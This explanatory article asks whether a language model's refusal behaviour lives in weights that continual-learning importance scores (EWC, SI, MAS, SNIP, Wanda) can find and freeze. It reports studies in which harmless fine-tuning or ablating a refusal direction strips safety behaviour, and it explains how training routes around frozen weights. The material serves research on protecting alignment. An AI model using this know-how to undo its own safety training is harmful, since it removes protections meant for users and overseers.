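# Whether values can be localized in parameters that importance measures can find

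## What it would mean for a value to sit in particular weights

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it to behave well, which includes answering usefully and declining to help with, say, a cyberattack. Often they or their customers then train it on a new skill, such as writing code, and this can damage the good behaviour. One possible remedy is to find the weights (the numbers inside the model) on which the good behaviour depends, and keep them fixed while the rest of the model learns. The idea comes from continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a network can learn new things without losing earlier ones. This approach has worked reasonably well for tasks like recognising handwritten digits. Whether it could work for a model's values depends on whether a value sits in particular weights, and on whether anyone can find them.

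### Parameters, fine-tuning and forgetting

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights and some stored constants make up the network's parameters. Nearly all parameters are weights, so researchers use the two words almost interchangeably. A small language model by current standards has seven or eight billion parameters, and nobody decides what any one of them is for.

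To train the network, a developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad, and computes its gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly. The developer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many times. The gradient of the loss on a coding dataset contains information only about coding, so training on that dataset will shift a parameter that matters for refusing harmful requests if doing so improves the code. When a network loses old abilities this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

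Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In full fine-tuning, all the parameters can change. A less resource-intensive method, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), keeps the original weights fixed, places two thin matrices beside each large weight matrix, and trains only the thin ones. In the usual procedure, as described in *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, one of the two starts at zero, so the addition has no effect at first, and after training the developer adds the product of the two to the original matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 16 hold about 131,000 in total.

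Fine-tuning can badly damage a model's good behaviour even when the new data contain nothing objectionable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to train two open models on code, German-language summaries and science questions, one after the other, in all six possible orders. Llama-3-8B initially gave harmful answers to 5.8% of 240 harmful requests, and this rate rose to 33.5% on average. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. The order of the tasks mattered a lot. When the science questions came first, training on them raised Llama's rate only to 10.4%, but runs that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average.

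*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 85.7% on its test of one version of Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA with the same number of examples raised it to 24.5%. Full fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark of general knowledge, from 66.5% to 52.5%, so the damage at these settings went beyond refusal. Training after pretraining is also the source of a growing share of progress in capabilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

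### Where the idea of protecting important weights came from

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, started from the hypothesis that an animal keeps an old skill because the synapses that matter to it become less changeable. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to it during the new one, with a stronger penalty for weights that matter more. They tested EWC on digit images with shuffled pixels and on sequences of Atari games. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, introduced a closely related method that adds up, during training, how much each parameter's changes have lowered the loss. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural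 networks*, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting on small image tasks, though the network learns the new tasks slightly less well.

### Why a value is harder to test than a task

In the digit experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues define the old task by its dataset, compute each parameter's importance to that task, and check whether the network remembers it by testing on images of the same kind. No dataset defines honesty in this way, because a model can be honest or dishonest in situations nobody has listed. It could pass any finite set of honesty tests and still lie about something else. The closest measurable thing is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Nearly all the experiments on language models measure the disposition to decline harmful requests.

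In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) make this substitution openly, treating safety training as the first task in a sequence and the user's data as the second. They define the safety task by 10,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts paired with refusals and half harmless prompts that only sound harmful. With no protection, LLaMA2-7B gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful test prompts after later training on maths problems, but to only 6.2% after training on the sentiment of film reviews. Treating safety as a task makes the problem tractable, but it also means that safety can be called "preserved" only for prompts roughly like those used to define the task.

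Even within this narrow area, the choice of measure matters. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, but that wouldn't show it had good values. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore count harmful answers separately from refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In one condition that used replay, which mixes stored examples of the old behaviour into the new training, Mistral's harmful answers fell to 1.0%, but its refusals of difficult but harmless requests rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning moved Llama in the opposite direction, reducing its refusals of such requests from 72.4% to 12.3% and increasing its harmful answers. A natural reading is that the training made the model more willing to answer any request, which is a cruder change than losing a value, or even losing the ability to recognise harm.

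Judged misalignment is a broader stand-in for values. Researchers ask a model open-ended questions, and people or another model grade the answers for harmful aims or attitudes. This is closer to what people mean by values, but the result depends on the questions and the judge.

With any of these measures, results on refusal don't support confident conclusions about values in general. Failures to localize refusal seem to generalize more safely than successes, because refusal is a comparatively easy target. Developers train it directly, and the first few words of an answer usually reveal it. If no method can localize refusal, it would be surprising if honesty were easier to localize. A method that does localize refusal might rely on those two features and so not work for honesty.

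### Four claims inside the word "localized"

When someone calls a behaviour localized, they may be making any of four claims.

- *Necessity*: removing a small set of parameters removes the behaviour. Researchers test this by ablation, setting the chosen parameters to zero.
- *Separability*: removing them leaves other behaviour more or less intact.
- *Consistency*: different sets of examples lead to the same parameters.
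- *Protection*: holding those parameters fixed while the model learns something else preserves the behaviour.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose three criteria for a "safety region" that largely overlap with the criteria above. Their "locality" is separability, and their "convergent identifiability" is consistency. Their "reliability" means that interfering with the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. Interfering can mean either ablating the region or freezing it during harmful fine-tuning, so reliability combines necessity and protection. They note that most earlier work had checked reliability and locality to some extent but had not verified consistency. Researchers also disagree on what a region consists of. Some select individual weights, while others select whole neurons (rows or columns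 of a weight matrix), runs of consecutive layers, or entries of LoRA matrices.

Necessity and protection can be completely separate, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal total is above zero, and two weights feed that total. Weight A passes on a signal that the request is harmful and contributes +2 when the signal is present. Weight B passes on a general push towards answering and contributes −1 to every request. The total is therefore +1 for a harmful request, which the model refuses, and −1 for a harmless one, which it answers.

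If A is set to zero, the harmful request also gives −1 and the model complies, so A is necessary. Separability holds because harmless requests never used A, so removing it doesn't affect them. Consistency holds because every collection of harmful requests triggers the same signal, so an ablation test on any of them identifies A. Now suppose the developer freezes A and fine-tunes the model on a thousand cheerful answers to harmless questions. Stronger pushes towards answering lower the loss on that data, so B grows until it contributes −3. A harmful request now gives 2 − 3 = −1, and the model complies even though A hasn't changed. This is called rerouting, because the behaviour changed through a parameter that wasn't frozen.

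Ablation would not have identified B as a weight to protect, because setting B to zero makes refusal firmer. A score based on sensitivity to small changes would have flagged it, because the total responds to B's contribution as much as to A's. The developer could then freeze B too, but the new training needs that weight, and a real network may contain many like it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on the fact that many settings of a large network give the same performance, which makes it likely that a good solution to the new task lies near the old one. The same spare capacity leaves new training many ways to undo an old behaviour without changing the protected weights.

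The reverse can also happen. If two weights each carried the harm signal at full strength, removing either one alone would change nothing, so neither would pass a test of necessity. Yet holding one fixed would preserve the behaviour if the other drifted to zero, as long as B did not change.

Something like the drift in B may occur in real models. Guo and colleagues decoded a model's intermediate layers before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, to see which words each layer favoured as the start of an answer to a harmful request. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words climbed earlier and ended higher. They froze no weights in that experiment, so it shows how refusal can break but doesn't test whether freezing weights would protect it.

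LoRA fine-tuning erodes refusal even though it freezes every original weight, but this is not a clean test of whether refusal sits in those weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to the original matrix, and only the sum acts on the input, so the weights applied to the input do change.

### Three pictures of refusal

Researchers disagree about what there is to find. One view is that refusal depends on a compact mechanism. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction mediates refusal in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and that removing it nearly eliminates refusals of harmful prompts. A direction here is a pattern across the activations, the numbers a network computes for each input. Other researchers have located safety in a narrow band of middle layers, or in roughly 5% of neurons.

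Guo and colleagues favour a version of this picture, in which the late layers connect recognising a harm to refusing. They measured how strongly changes in the weights affect the probability of the right answer. The strongest directions of change accounted for 49% of the measured effect for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. They also copied the aligned model's internal state after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the output step uses only the final layer's state, so the swap carries over whatever any earlier layer contributed.

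A direction of change in the weights is a particular combination of adjustments, and it can involve small changes to every weight in a matrix. Many layers can also write to a single direction in the activations. Refusal could therefore be compact in either sense without depending on a small set of weights that could be frozen to protect it.

On the second picture, refusal is distributed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado list studies that found a multidimensional cone of refusal directions, several independent directions, or a representation more spread out than any single vector. Their own results on Llama also suggest that refusal is distributed. Removing the refusal direction from the original model eliminated 69% of its refusals of harmful prompts. After training the model with replayed refusals, they extracted the direction again and removed it, which eliminated only 6% of refusals. The trained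 model refused at least as often as the original, but largely by some other means. They looked for one direction at one fixed layer, so a compact mechanism elsewhere in the network remains possible.

In the third picture, which weights matter depends on context. A request for a weapon and a request to harass a colleague might engage different weights early on, even if both lead to the same refusal. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks trained on digits, where two tasks with very different inputs depended on largely different weights in the early layers and on shared ones near the output. If refusal works this way, importance scores from one set of harmful prompts could identify weights that matter for those prompts but miss the ones that matter for others. Li and colleagues found that different sets of harmful prompts do not lead to one stable region, which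 fits this picture. It also fits a simpler explanation, which they leave open, that a well-defined region exists but current methods are not good enough to find it.

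## What importance scores measure, and what they miss

An importance score estimates how much a chosen behaviour depends on one parameter. Researchers run a trained network on examples of the behaviour (the identification set) and apply a formula to the resulting activations or gradients. Different formulas measure different things, so a weight near the top of one ranking can be near the bottom of another. The choice of formula therefore matters for protecting a value, because later training can change a parameter with a score near zero almost freely.

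### Deriving the EWC penalty

Suppose training on task A has brought a network's parameters to θ*, a local minimum of the loss L_A(θ), and the developer now wants to train the network on task B. If A's data were still available, the developer could minimise the sum of the two losses, L_A(θ) + L_B(θ). EWC replaces L_A with an approximation that needs no data.

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss looks like a bowl, and a second-order Taylor expansion describes its shape:

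L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of task A's loss around θ* in every direction. The expansion has no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum, and the constant L_A(θ*) has no effect on training. So the developer needs to keep only θ* and H from task A.

H is too big to store, since it has an entry for every pair of parameters. EWC therefore makes two further approximations. It replaces H with the Fisher information, which Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, justifies by assuming that the network already predicts task A almost perfectly. Then it keeps only the diagonal entries, one per parameter. The loss for training on B becomes

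L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Strictly, λ should be the number of examples in task A, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value with a force of λFᵢ times the distance moved. The parameter comes to rest where this pull balances the push from the new task, so the distance it moves is the push divided by λFᵢ. A parameter with a high score can therefore still move if the new task pushes hard enough, and the penalty doesn't restrain a parameter with a score of zero.

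The formula also has a Bayesian reading, in which the probability distribution over parameter values after task A becomes the starting distribution, or prior, for task B. EWC approximates that distribution with a bell curve centered on θ*, which is narrower for parameters with higher Fisher information.

The derivation covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues add another penalty centred on the parameters as they stood after task B, and Huszár objects that this counts task A twice. Suppose a network has one parameter, with loss ½θ² on A and ½(θ − 2)² on B. Training on A ends at 0, and training on B with the penalty (λ = 1) ends at 1, which already takes A into account. The correct summary of both tasks is a single penalty centred on 1 with twice the curvature. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 1 combine into one centred on 0.5, which favours the older task. Huszár notes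 that tuning λ separately for each task can hide this bias. Kirkpatrick's group defended the original version in a 2018 reply, describing the penalty in the title as "empirically valid". *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (2022) cites that reply.

If task A is safety training, a bias towards it might be welcome. The corrected version has a drawback in that case, because its anchor moves after every task. If task B has already weakened the model's refusals, the penalty during task C holds the parameters near where task B left them.

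### The Fisher information, and what its diagonal leaves out

For a single parameter, the Fisher information is

Fᵢ = E_x E_y [ (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)² ]

E_x is an average over inputs x from the identification set. E_y is an average over possible outputs y, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The derivative measures how much a slight increase in the parameter would raise or lower the log-probability of y, and squaring it keeps rises and falls from cancelling.

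This quantity measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in the parameter. More precisely, if δ is a small change to all the parameters, ½ δᵀFδ approximates the average KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The definition doesn't use correct answers, so the quantity doesn't show whether a change makes the output better or worse.

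Each off-diagonal entry of the full matrix F is the average product of two parameters' gradients. For a model with eight billion parameters, F would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) calls the exact matrix intractable for modern networks and, like EWC, keeps only the diagonal, which cuts storage from p² numbers to p for a model with p parameters.

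Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can overestimate or underestimate the harm from changing weights. Suppose a network has two weights and its output depends only on their sum, w₁ + w₂, with units chosen so that the Fisher value of each weight is 1. Both weights always have the same gradient, so every entry of the Fisher matrix is 1, including the off-diagonal ones. If w₁ rises by 1 and w₂ falls by 1, the sum stays the same and the true increase in loss, ½ δᵀFδ, is 0, but the diagonal penalty (with λ = 1) is ½(1 + 1) = 1. If both weights rise by 1 instead, the true increase is ½ · 2² = 2, but the diagonal penalty is still 1.

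The underestimate grows with the number of weights that contribute to the output. If the output depends on the sum of a thousand weights and each moves by a thousandth, the sum moves by 1 and the true increase in loss is ½. The diagonal penalty is 0.0005, a thousand times too small. Training on a new task that changes the sum would move the weights in this way, because the gradient is the same for all thousand. Raising λ a thousandfold would correct the penalty in this direction, but it would also impose a prohibitive penalty on harmless changes that leave the sum the same. If refusal depends on a direction to which many weights contribute, as some of the evidence suggests, EWC would face this problem.

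Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked their own scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. The network tolerated noise better when the weights with high Fisher values received less of it, so the scores carry some information. Then they added noise only where the Fisher estimate implied that the output wouldn't change at all, but this hurt performance as much as the noise in the previous test. They concluded that the method is "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". The experiment doesn't show whether the error comes from dropping the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, from measuring sensitivity at a single point, or from both. In any of these cases, a low score is weak evidence that a parameter is safe to change.

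### How the Fisher information is computed in practice

The original EWC paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher information, and later papers rarely say how they did it. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five methods:

- the exact calculation, which covers every possible output for every training example;
- the same calculation on only 500 examples;
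- one output per example, sampled from the model's own probabilities;
- the correct label alone, which gives the "empirical Fisher";
- the empirical Fisher with gradients added up over a batch of examples before squaring.

The batched method can give very inaccurate importance scores. If two examples give a weight gradients of 3 and −3, the average of the squares is 9, but the batched method squares the sum, which gives 0. This method is still probably the most common version in continual learning, because two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it.

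On a simple sequence of digit tasks, all five methods reached about 99% accuracy after van de Ven tuned λ, compared with 85.4% without EWC. But the best λ differed by orders of magnitude between methods, so copying a value from another paper could leave the penalty far too weak. The methods differed slightly on a harder sequence built from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The exact calculation reached 84.9%, the 500-example version 84.6%, and the other three between 83.3% and 83.8%, compared with 69.5% with no protection. When computing power is limited, van de Ven recommends using fewer examples and keeping the calculation exact.

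That advice is hard to follow for language models. As Zenke and colleagues pointed out, the computation needed for the exact method grows in proportion to the number of possible outputs. Those image tasks have two classes each, whereas Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, works with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The exact method would need a separate gradient for each token at every position in the text. Sampling outputs from the model takes less computation and estimates the same quantity without bias. The empirical Fisher estimates a different quantity, and the difference is largest when the model is confident.

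### Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses

To credit each parameter with its share of the fall in the loss, the synaptic intelligence (SI) method of Zenke and colleagues multiplies the parameter's gradient gᵢ by its change Δθᵢ at every training step and adds up the products with the sign reversed. It then divides by the square of the parameter's total movement Dᵢ, plus a small constant ξ that prevents division by zero:

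Sᵢ = −Σₜ gᵢ(t) Δθᵢ(t) / (Dᵢ² + ξ)

Researchers can't compute this score from a finished model. They would need a record of the training that produced the behaviour, which the publisher of an open model may not release.

*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) takes a finished network and measures how sensitive the size of its output f(x) is to each parameter:

Sᵢ = E_x | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

This method, MAS for short, needs inputs but no labels, so a developer could compute it on whatever data the network meets in use.

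Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, argues that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, although neither method's inventors derived it that way. SI does so by an accident of implementation. It uses the same small batch of data to estimate the gradient and to update the parameter, so the random noise in the batch is multiplied by itself and never averages out. The sum that SI computes therefore tracks the squared noisy gradients, which roughly measure the Fisher information. Adam, the optimiser Zenke and colleagues used, divides each update by the square root of a running average of those squares, which leaves a square root.

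Benzing tested this with two versions of the score. One used independent batches, which removed the bias and left what SI was meant to measure, and the other contained only the bias. On a sequence of image tasks from CIFAR, standard SI reached 74.4% accuracy, the bias-only version 75.1% and the unbiased version 72.5%. If SI works because of the bias, large batches should make it worse, since they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048, its accuracy fell to 70.0%. In the same tests, MAS scored 73.7%, the square root of the Fisher 73.5% and the Fisher 73.1%.

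Taking a square root doesn't change the order of the scores, so EWC, SI and MAS would select much the same top 1% of parameters, to the extent that Benzing's approximation holds. If all three identify the same parameters as responsible for refusal, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

### Deleting a weight and changing it

Another family of scores comes from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. The EWC approximation already contains one of them. Deleting a weight moves it from wᵢ to 0, a distance of wᵢ, so the estimated damage is

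½ Fᵢ wᵢ²

Optimal brain damage, a pruning method from the late 1980s, uses the same score, but with the second derivative of the loss in place of the Fisher value.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed a score for choosing which connections to delete before training even starts. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) explains it by imagining a switch on each weight, set to 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The derivative of the loss with respect to the switch equals the weight times its gradient, and SNIP takes the absolute value:

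| wᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ |

A weight's SNIP score approximates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. In a fully trained network the average gradient is close to zero, so the scores nearly vanish unless researchers take the absolute value for each example before averaging.

Wanda uses no gradients at all. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on compressing a Polish language model, writes the score for the weight from input j to output i as

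|wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖₂

where ‖xⱼ‖₂ is the overall size of input j across a small set of examples. The motivation is that some activations in language models are consistently much larger than the rest, so even a small weight attached to one of them can carry a lot of signal. Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output. If a researcher takes the top few per cent from every row of a matrix, the selection can't be concentrated in a few neurons, even if the behaviour is.

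Wanda also doesn't account for what happens after the layer it scores. A weight that passes on a strong signal will score high even if that signal doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

The pruning scores estimate the effect of deleting a weight, while the Fisher information estimates the effect of changing it slightly. They differ most clearly for a weight that is already zero. Deleting it does nothing, so optimal brain damage, SNIP and Wanda all give it a score of zero. But if its input carries a strong signal, moving the weight to −1 could reverse the model's decision, and its Fisher value can be high. Fine-tuning changes weights and hardly ever sets them to zero, so the effect of changing a weight is the relevant one for protecting a behaviour. Freezing the weights selected by a pruning score may leave weights like this one free to move.

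### Why firmly held behaviour can get a low score

Fisher scores have a different weakness, which shows up in the simplest possible model. Let a model choose between yes and no, with an input of 1 and a single weight w. The logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is then just w, and p is the probability of yes. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to w is 1 − p for yes and −p for no. Weighting the squares by the model's own probabilities gives

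F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At a logit of 1, p is 0.731 and F is about 0.197. At a logit of 6, p is 0.9975 and F is about 0.0025, so the firmly held behaviour scores about 80 times lower.

The table compares the scores for three versions of this model. The SNIP column is for the case where the correct answer is yes, and the last column gives the actual KL divergence when w is set to 0.

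| w | Fisher | ½Fw² | SNIP | Wanda | Actual effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.098 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 6 | 0.676 |

The low Fisher value correctly reflects that a small change to the weight at 6 barely affects the answer, but EWC also uses this value to set the penalty for large changes. Moving the weight from 6 to 0 would turn a nearly certain answer into a 50/50 guess and increase the loss by 0.676, yet the penalty is only 0.044. EWC's estimate for the weight at 1 is about right. Wanda ignores later layers, so it ranks the three weights correctly only because this model has none.

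In the spring calculation, a constant push that moves the weaker weight from 1 to 0.9 would move the firmer one about 80 times as far, from 6 to roughly −2. The firm behaviour would then reverse, while the tentative one would survive.

The empirical Fisher makes the problem worse. If the correct label is yes, the score is (1 − p)², which is about 0.072 at a logit of 1 and 0.000006 at a logit of 6, a ratio of about 12,000. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) gives the general rule that when a classifier's error ε on an example is small, the example's contribution to this score shrinks in proportion to ε².

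If this holds for refusal, the most reliable refusals would contribute least to the scores. A model may decline a blatant request almost every time and vary only in how it phrases the answer. Fisher scores computed over the whole answer would then mostly reflect weights that affect the wording.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify this vanishing as a main reason for EWC's poor results. Their fix, logits reversal, flips the sign of every logit when computing the scores but not when training the model. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. In the yes/no model, the empirical score becomes p², which is 0.53 at a logit of 1 and 0.995 at a logit of 6, so the firmer behaviour now scores higher.

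They tested the repair on image classifiers that learned new classes in stages without access to earlier images. Accuracy after the last stage rose in every setting. The largest gain, from 5.8% with plain EWC to 58.9% with the repair, was on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where the network learned 50 classes first and the rest in ten steps. The smallest gain, from 5.3% to 12.1%, was on a dataset of smaller images, where the network learned the classes in 20 equal steps. When Liu and Chang trained a vision-and-language model on four question-answering and reasoning tasks in a row, the repair cut forgetting of the second task from 90.7% to 27.5%, with almost no loss on new tasks.

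Some of the gain may instead come from a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, which van de Ven lists among the libraries that sum gradients before squaring them. If their plain EWC kept that default, they compared their method with an especially crude Fisher estimate.

In the same experiments, MAS usually did better than plain EWC, sometimes by a lot (45.3% against 20.8% in one setting), so the close match Benzing found between the scores doesn't hold everywhere. Liu and Chang criticize MAS for giving high scores to weights that produce large negative logits, which belong to answers the model has almost ruled out. They call this redundant protection. Their criticism seems fair for image classes, but it is less obvious for refusal, where keeping compliant answers ruled out is arguably part of the behaviour.

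Wiest attributes the vanishing to a more general property of the empirical Fisher, which weights each example by the squared size of its output error. Examples that the model already handles well therefore count for very little. Improved EWC divides this factor out, apart from a small damping term that keeps the division stable. Without damping, both behaviours in the yes/no model score exactly 1.

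The weighting also gives bad examples too much influence. Wiest trained a small network on 512 points after flipping 5% of the labels. The mislabelled points accounted for 78% of the total importance under ordinary EWC but about 5% under the improved version. An identification set of refusals could have a similar problem, because the few requests the model nearly complied with would dominate the scores.

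The gains in Wiest's tests are much smaller than the largest that Liu and Chang report. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other unusual renderings of objects, Improved EWC beat ordinary EWC by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1), with all settings chosen before the final test. On TRACE, a language benchmark, the two performed about equally well. In a broader comparison that reported each method's best configuration, logits reversal scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, slightly below ordinary EWC's 59.8%. On an image segmentation task, it scored 30.8%, far above ordinary EWC's 9.5% but below Improved EWC's 46.8%.

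The vanishing is a real mathematical effect, but its practical importance seems to depend heavily on the task and the baseline. None of these experiments measured refusal, harmful answers or anything closer to a value, so they don't show whether either repair would make EWC better at preserving a disposition.

### Features missing from the identification set

Neither repair helps when the examples never activate the relevant part of the network. Sweeney states that in a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for a weight on a given example is the incoming activation times the error that comes back from the output, so the gradient is zero whenever the activation is zero.

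Suppose a model's refusals depend on the sum 3x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ signals a request about weapons and x₂ signals a request to harass someone. The two weights matter equally. But if the identification set contains only requests about weapons, x₂ is zero in every example, so the second weight has a Fisher score of zero. Later training could then change that weight by any amount without an EWC penalty, and a test on weapons requests would not detect the change.

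Other importance formulas have the same problem. MAS and SNIP also depend on gradients, SI would record no contribution from training on those examples, and Wanda multiplies the weight by the size of its input, which is zero here. Logits reversal and Improved EWC do not help either, because they adjust the error, and the missing factor here is the activation.

In real networks, many internal signals are faint rather than absent, so the neglected weight might get a low score instead of zero. Weights for rare features can also score low, because the scores are averages. If a feature appears in one example out of a thousand, its weight gets about a thousandth of the score it would get if the feature appeared in all of them with the same strength and error. *Memory Aware Synapses* treats this as desirable and argues that forgetting should depend on how often a network uses a piece of knowledge.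 That makes sense for recognising objects but much less sense for a value, since some of the situations where honesty or restraint matters most may be very rare.

Wiest acknowledges a version of this limitation for both EWC and Improved EWC. Each reduces the old task to one averaged set of scores, which can hide a sensitivity that exists only for some inputs. The scores also describe the network as it was when they were measured, so they can go out of date as training changes the parameters. Wiest suggests storing separate scores for different kinds of input, or recomputing the scores during training. Separate scores take more storage, and recomputing them requires the old examples, which EWC was designed to do without.

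## Whether holding some parameters fixed can hold a behaviour fixed: the theory

Freezing a weight stops it from changing, but the network's output also depends on the parameters that new training can still change. In the earlier refusal example, the weight that undid the behaviour already served another function. New training can also undo a behaviour through a weight that had no effect before the training started.

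### Ways around a frozen weight

Suppose that x signals a harmful request and that the push towards refusing it is

y = (w + v)x

with w = 1 and v = 0. A developer freezes w and trains the model on data for which a lower y gives a lower loss, perhaps harmless questions that sound harmful enough to trigger x. Training moves v to −1, and y is then zero for every request, although w is still 1.

A score based on removal would have left v free, since v starts at zero. The Fisher information, however, is the same for v as for w. Suppose the Fisher information and x are both 1, and the new loss is ½y². An EWC penalty with λ = 9 then lets v fall only to −0.1, which leaves y at 0.9.

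A parallel path like v is the simplest way for training to change the behaviour while w stays fixed. A later layer can also override the result. If y = u(wx), training can reduce u to zero without changing w. An earlier layer can have the same effect if it stops passing on the signal that w multiplies. Refusal may fail because of changes in later layers, since Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning concentrates the model's sensitivity in its late MLP modules, while the internal representation of harm survives. MLP modules are the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

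The developer can also open a route by adding parameters, as LoRA does. The added matrix plays the part of v and can cancel any frozen weight it sits beside. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, LoRA matrices above a certain rank can turn a frozen network into an exact copy of a smaller target network. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't cover any particular training method. It therefore shows that a route exists, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning would take it.

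Testing the finished model doesn't show how easily training could use such a route. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that a model can pass every input-output test and still become misaligned after a single gradient step, even on harmless data. The possible damage grows without limit as the network gains spare parameters.

A small example shows how this could happen. Let y = (w + ab)x, with w frozen at 1, a = 0 and x = 1. The output is 1 whatever b is. If the gradient of the new loss with respect to y is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step lowers a by 0.01b and therefore lowers y by 0.01b². With b = 1 the output falls only to 0.99, but with b = 10 it falls to 0. The two models behave identically before the step, but their Fisher scores differ because the score for a is proportional to b². This is an argument for importance scores, since they carry information about fragility that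 no test of behaviour can provide.

### How training can drift into sensitive directions

A developer might therefore protect every direction of change that the behaviour is sensitive to. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this can fail too, even when the new training seems unrelated to the behaviour.

They measure a behaviour by the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of ideal responses. If the original model already matches the ideal exactly, a small change Δθ to the parameters lowers this average by

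behaviour loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the full Fisher matrix for the behaviour's prompts, not only the diagonal that EWC keeps.

Under the formula, a random update should do little damage. If only ten directions matter in a model with a billion parameters, a random update has about a hundred-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this result but reject it as a description of real fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on harmless data damages refusal far more than it predicts. Real updates aren't random, and the Fisher matrix changes as the parameters change.

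In its place they propose an Alignment Instability Condition with three parts:

- *Low-rank sensitivity*: the behaviour is highly sensitive to change in a few directions and almost insensitive in all the others.
- *Initial orthogonality*: at the start, the gradient of the new task's loss has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- *Curvature coupling*: as the model follows that gradient, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. A number γ sets the minimum strength of this effect, weighted by the Fisher matrix.

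To see what follows, write g for the new task's gradient at the start and H for the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. Springer and colleagues treat training as a continuous process, in which the parameters move by

Δθ(t) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

after a short time t. The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, because of initial orthogonality. The second does contribute, because of curvature coupling, so the drift in those directions grows as t². Behaviour loss depends on the square of the drift and therefore grows as t⁴, with a leading term of γ²t⁴/8. Had the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, the drift would have grown as t and the loss as t².

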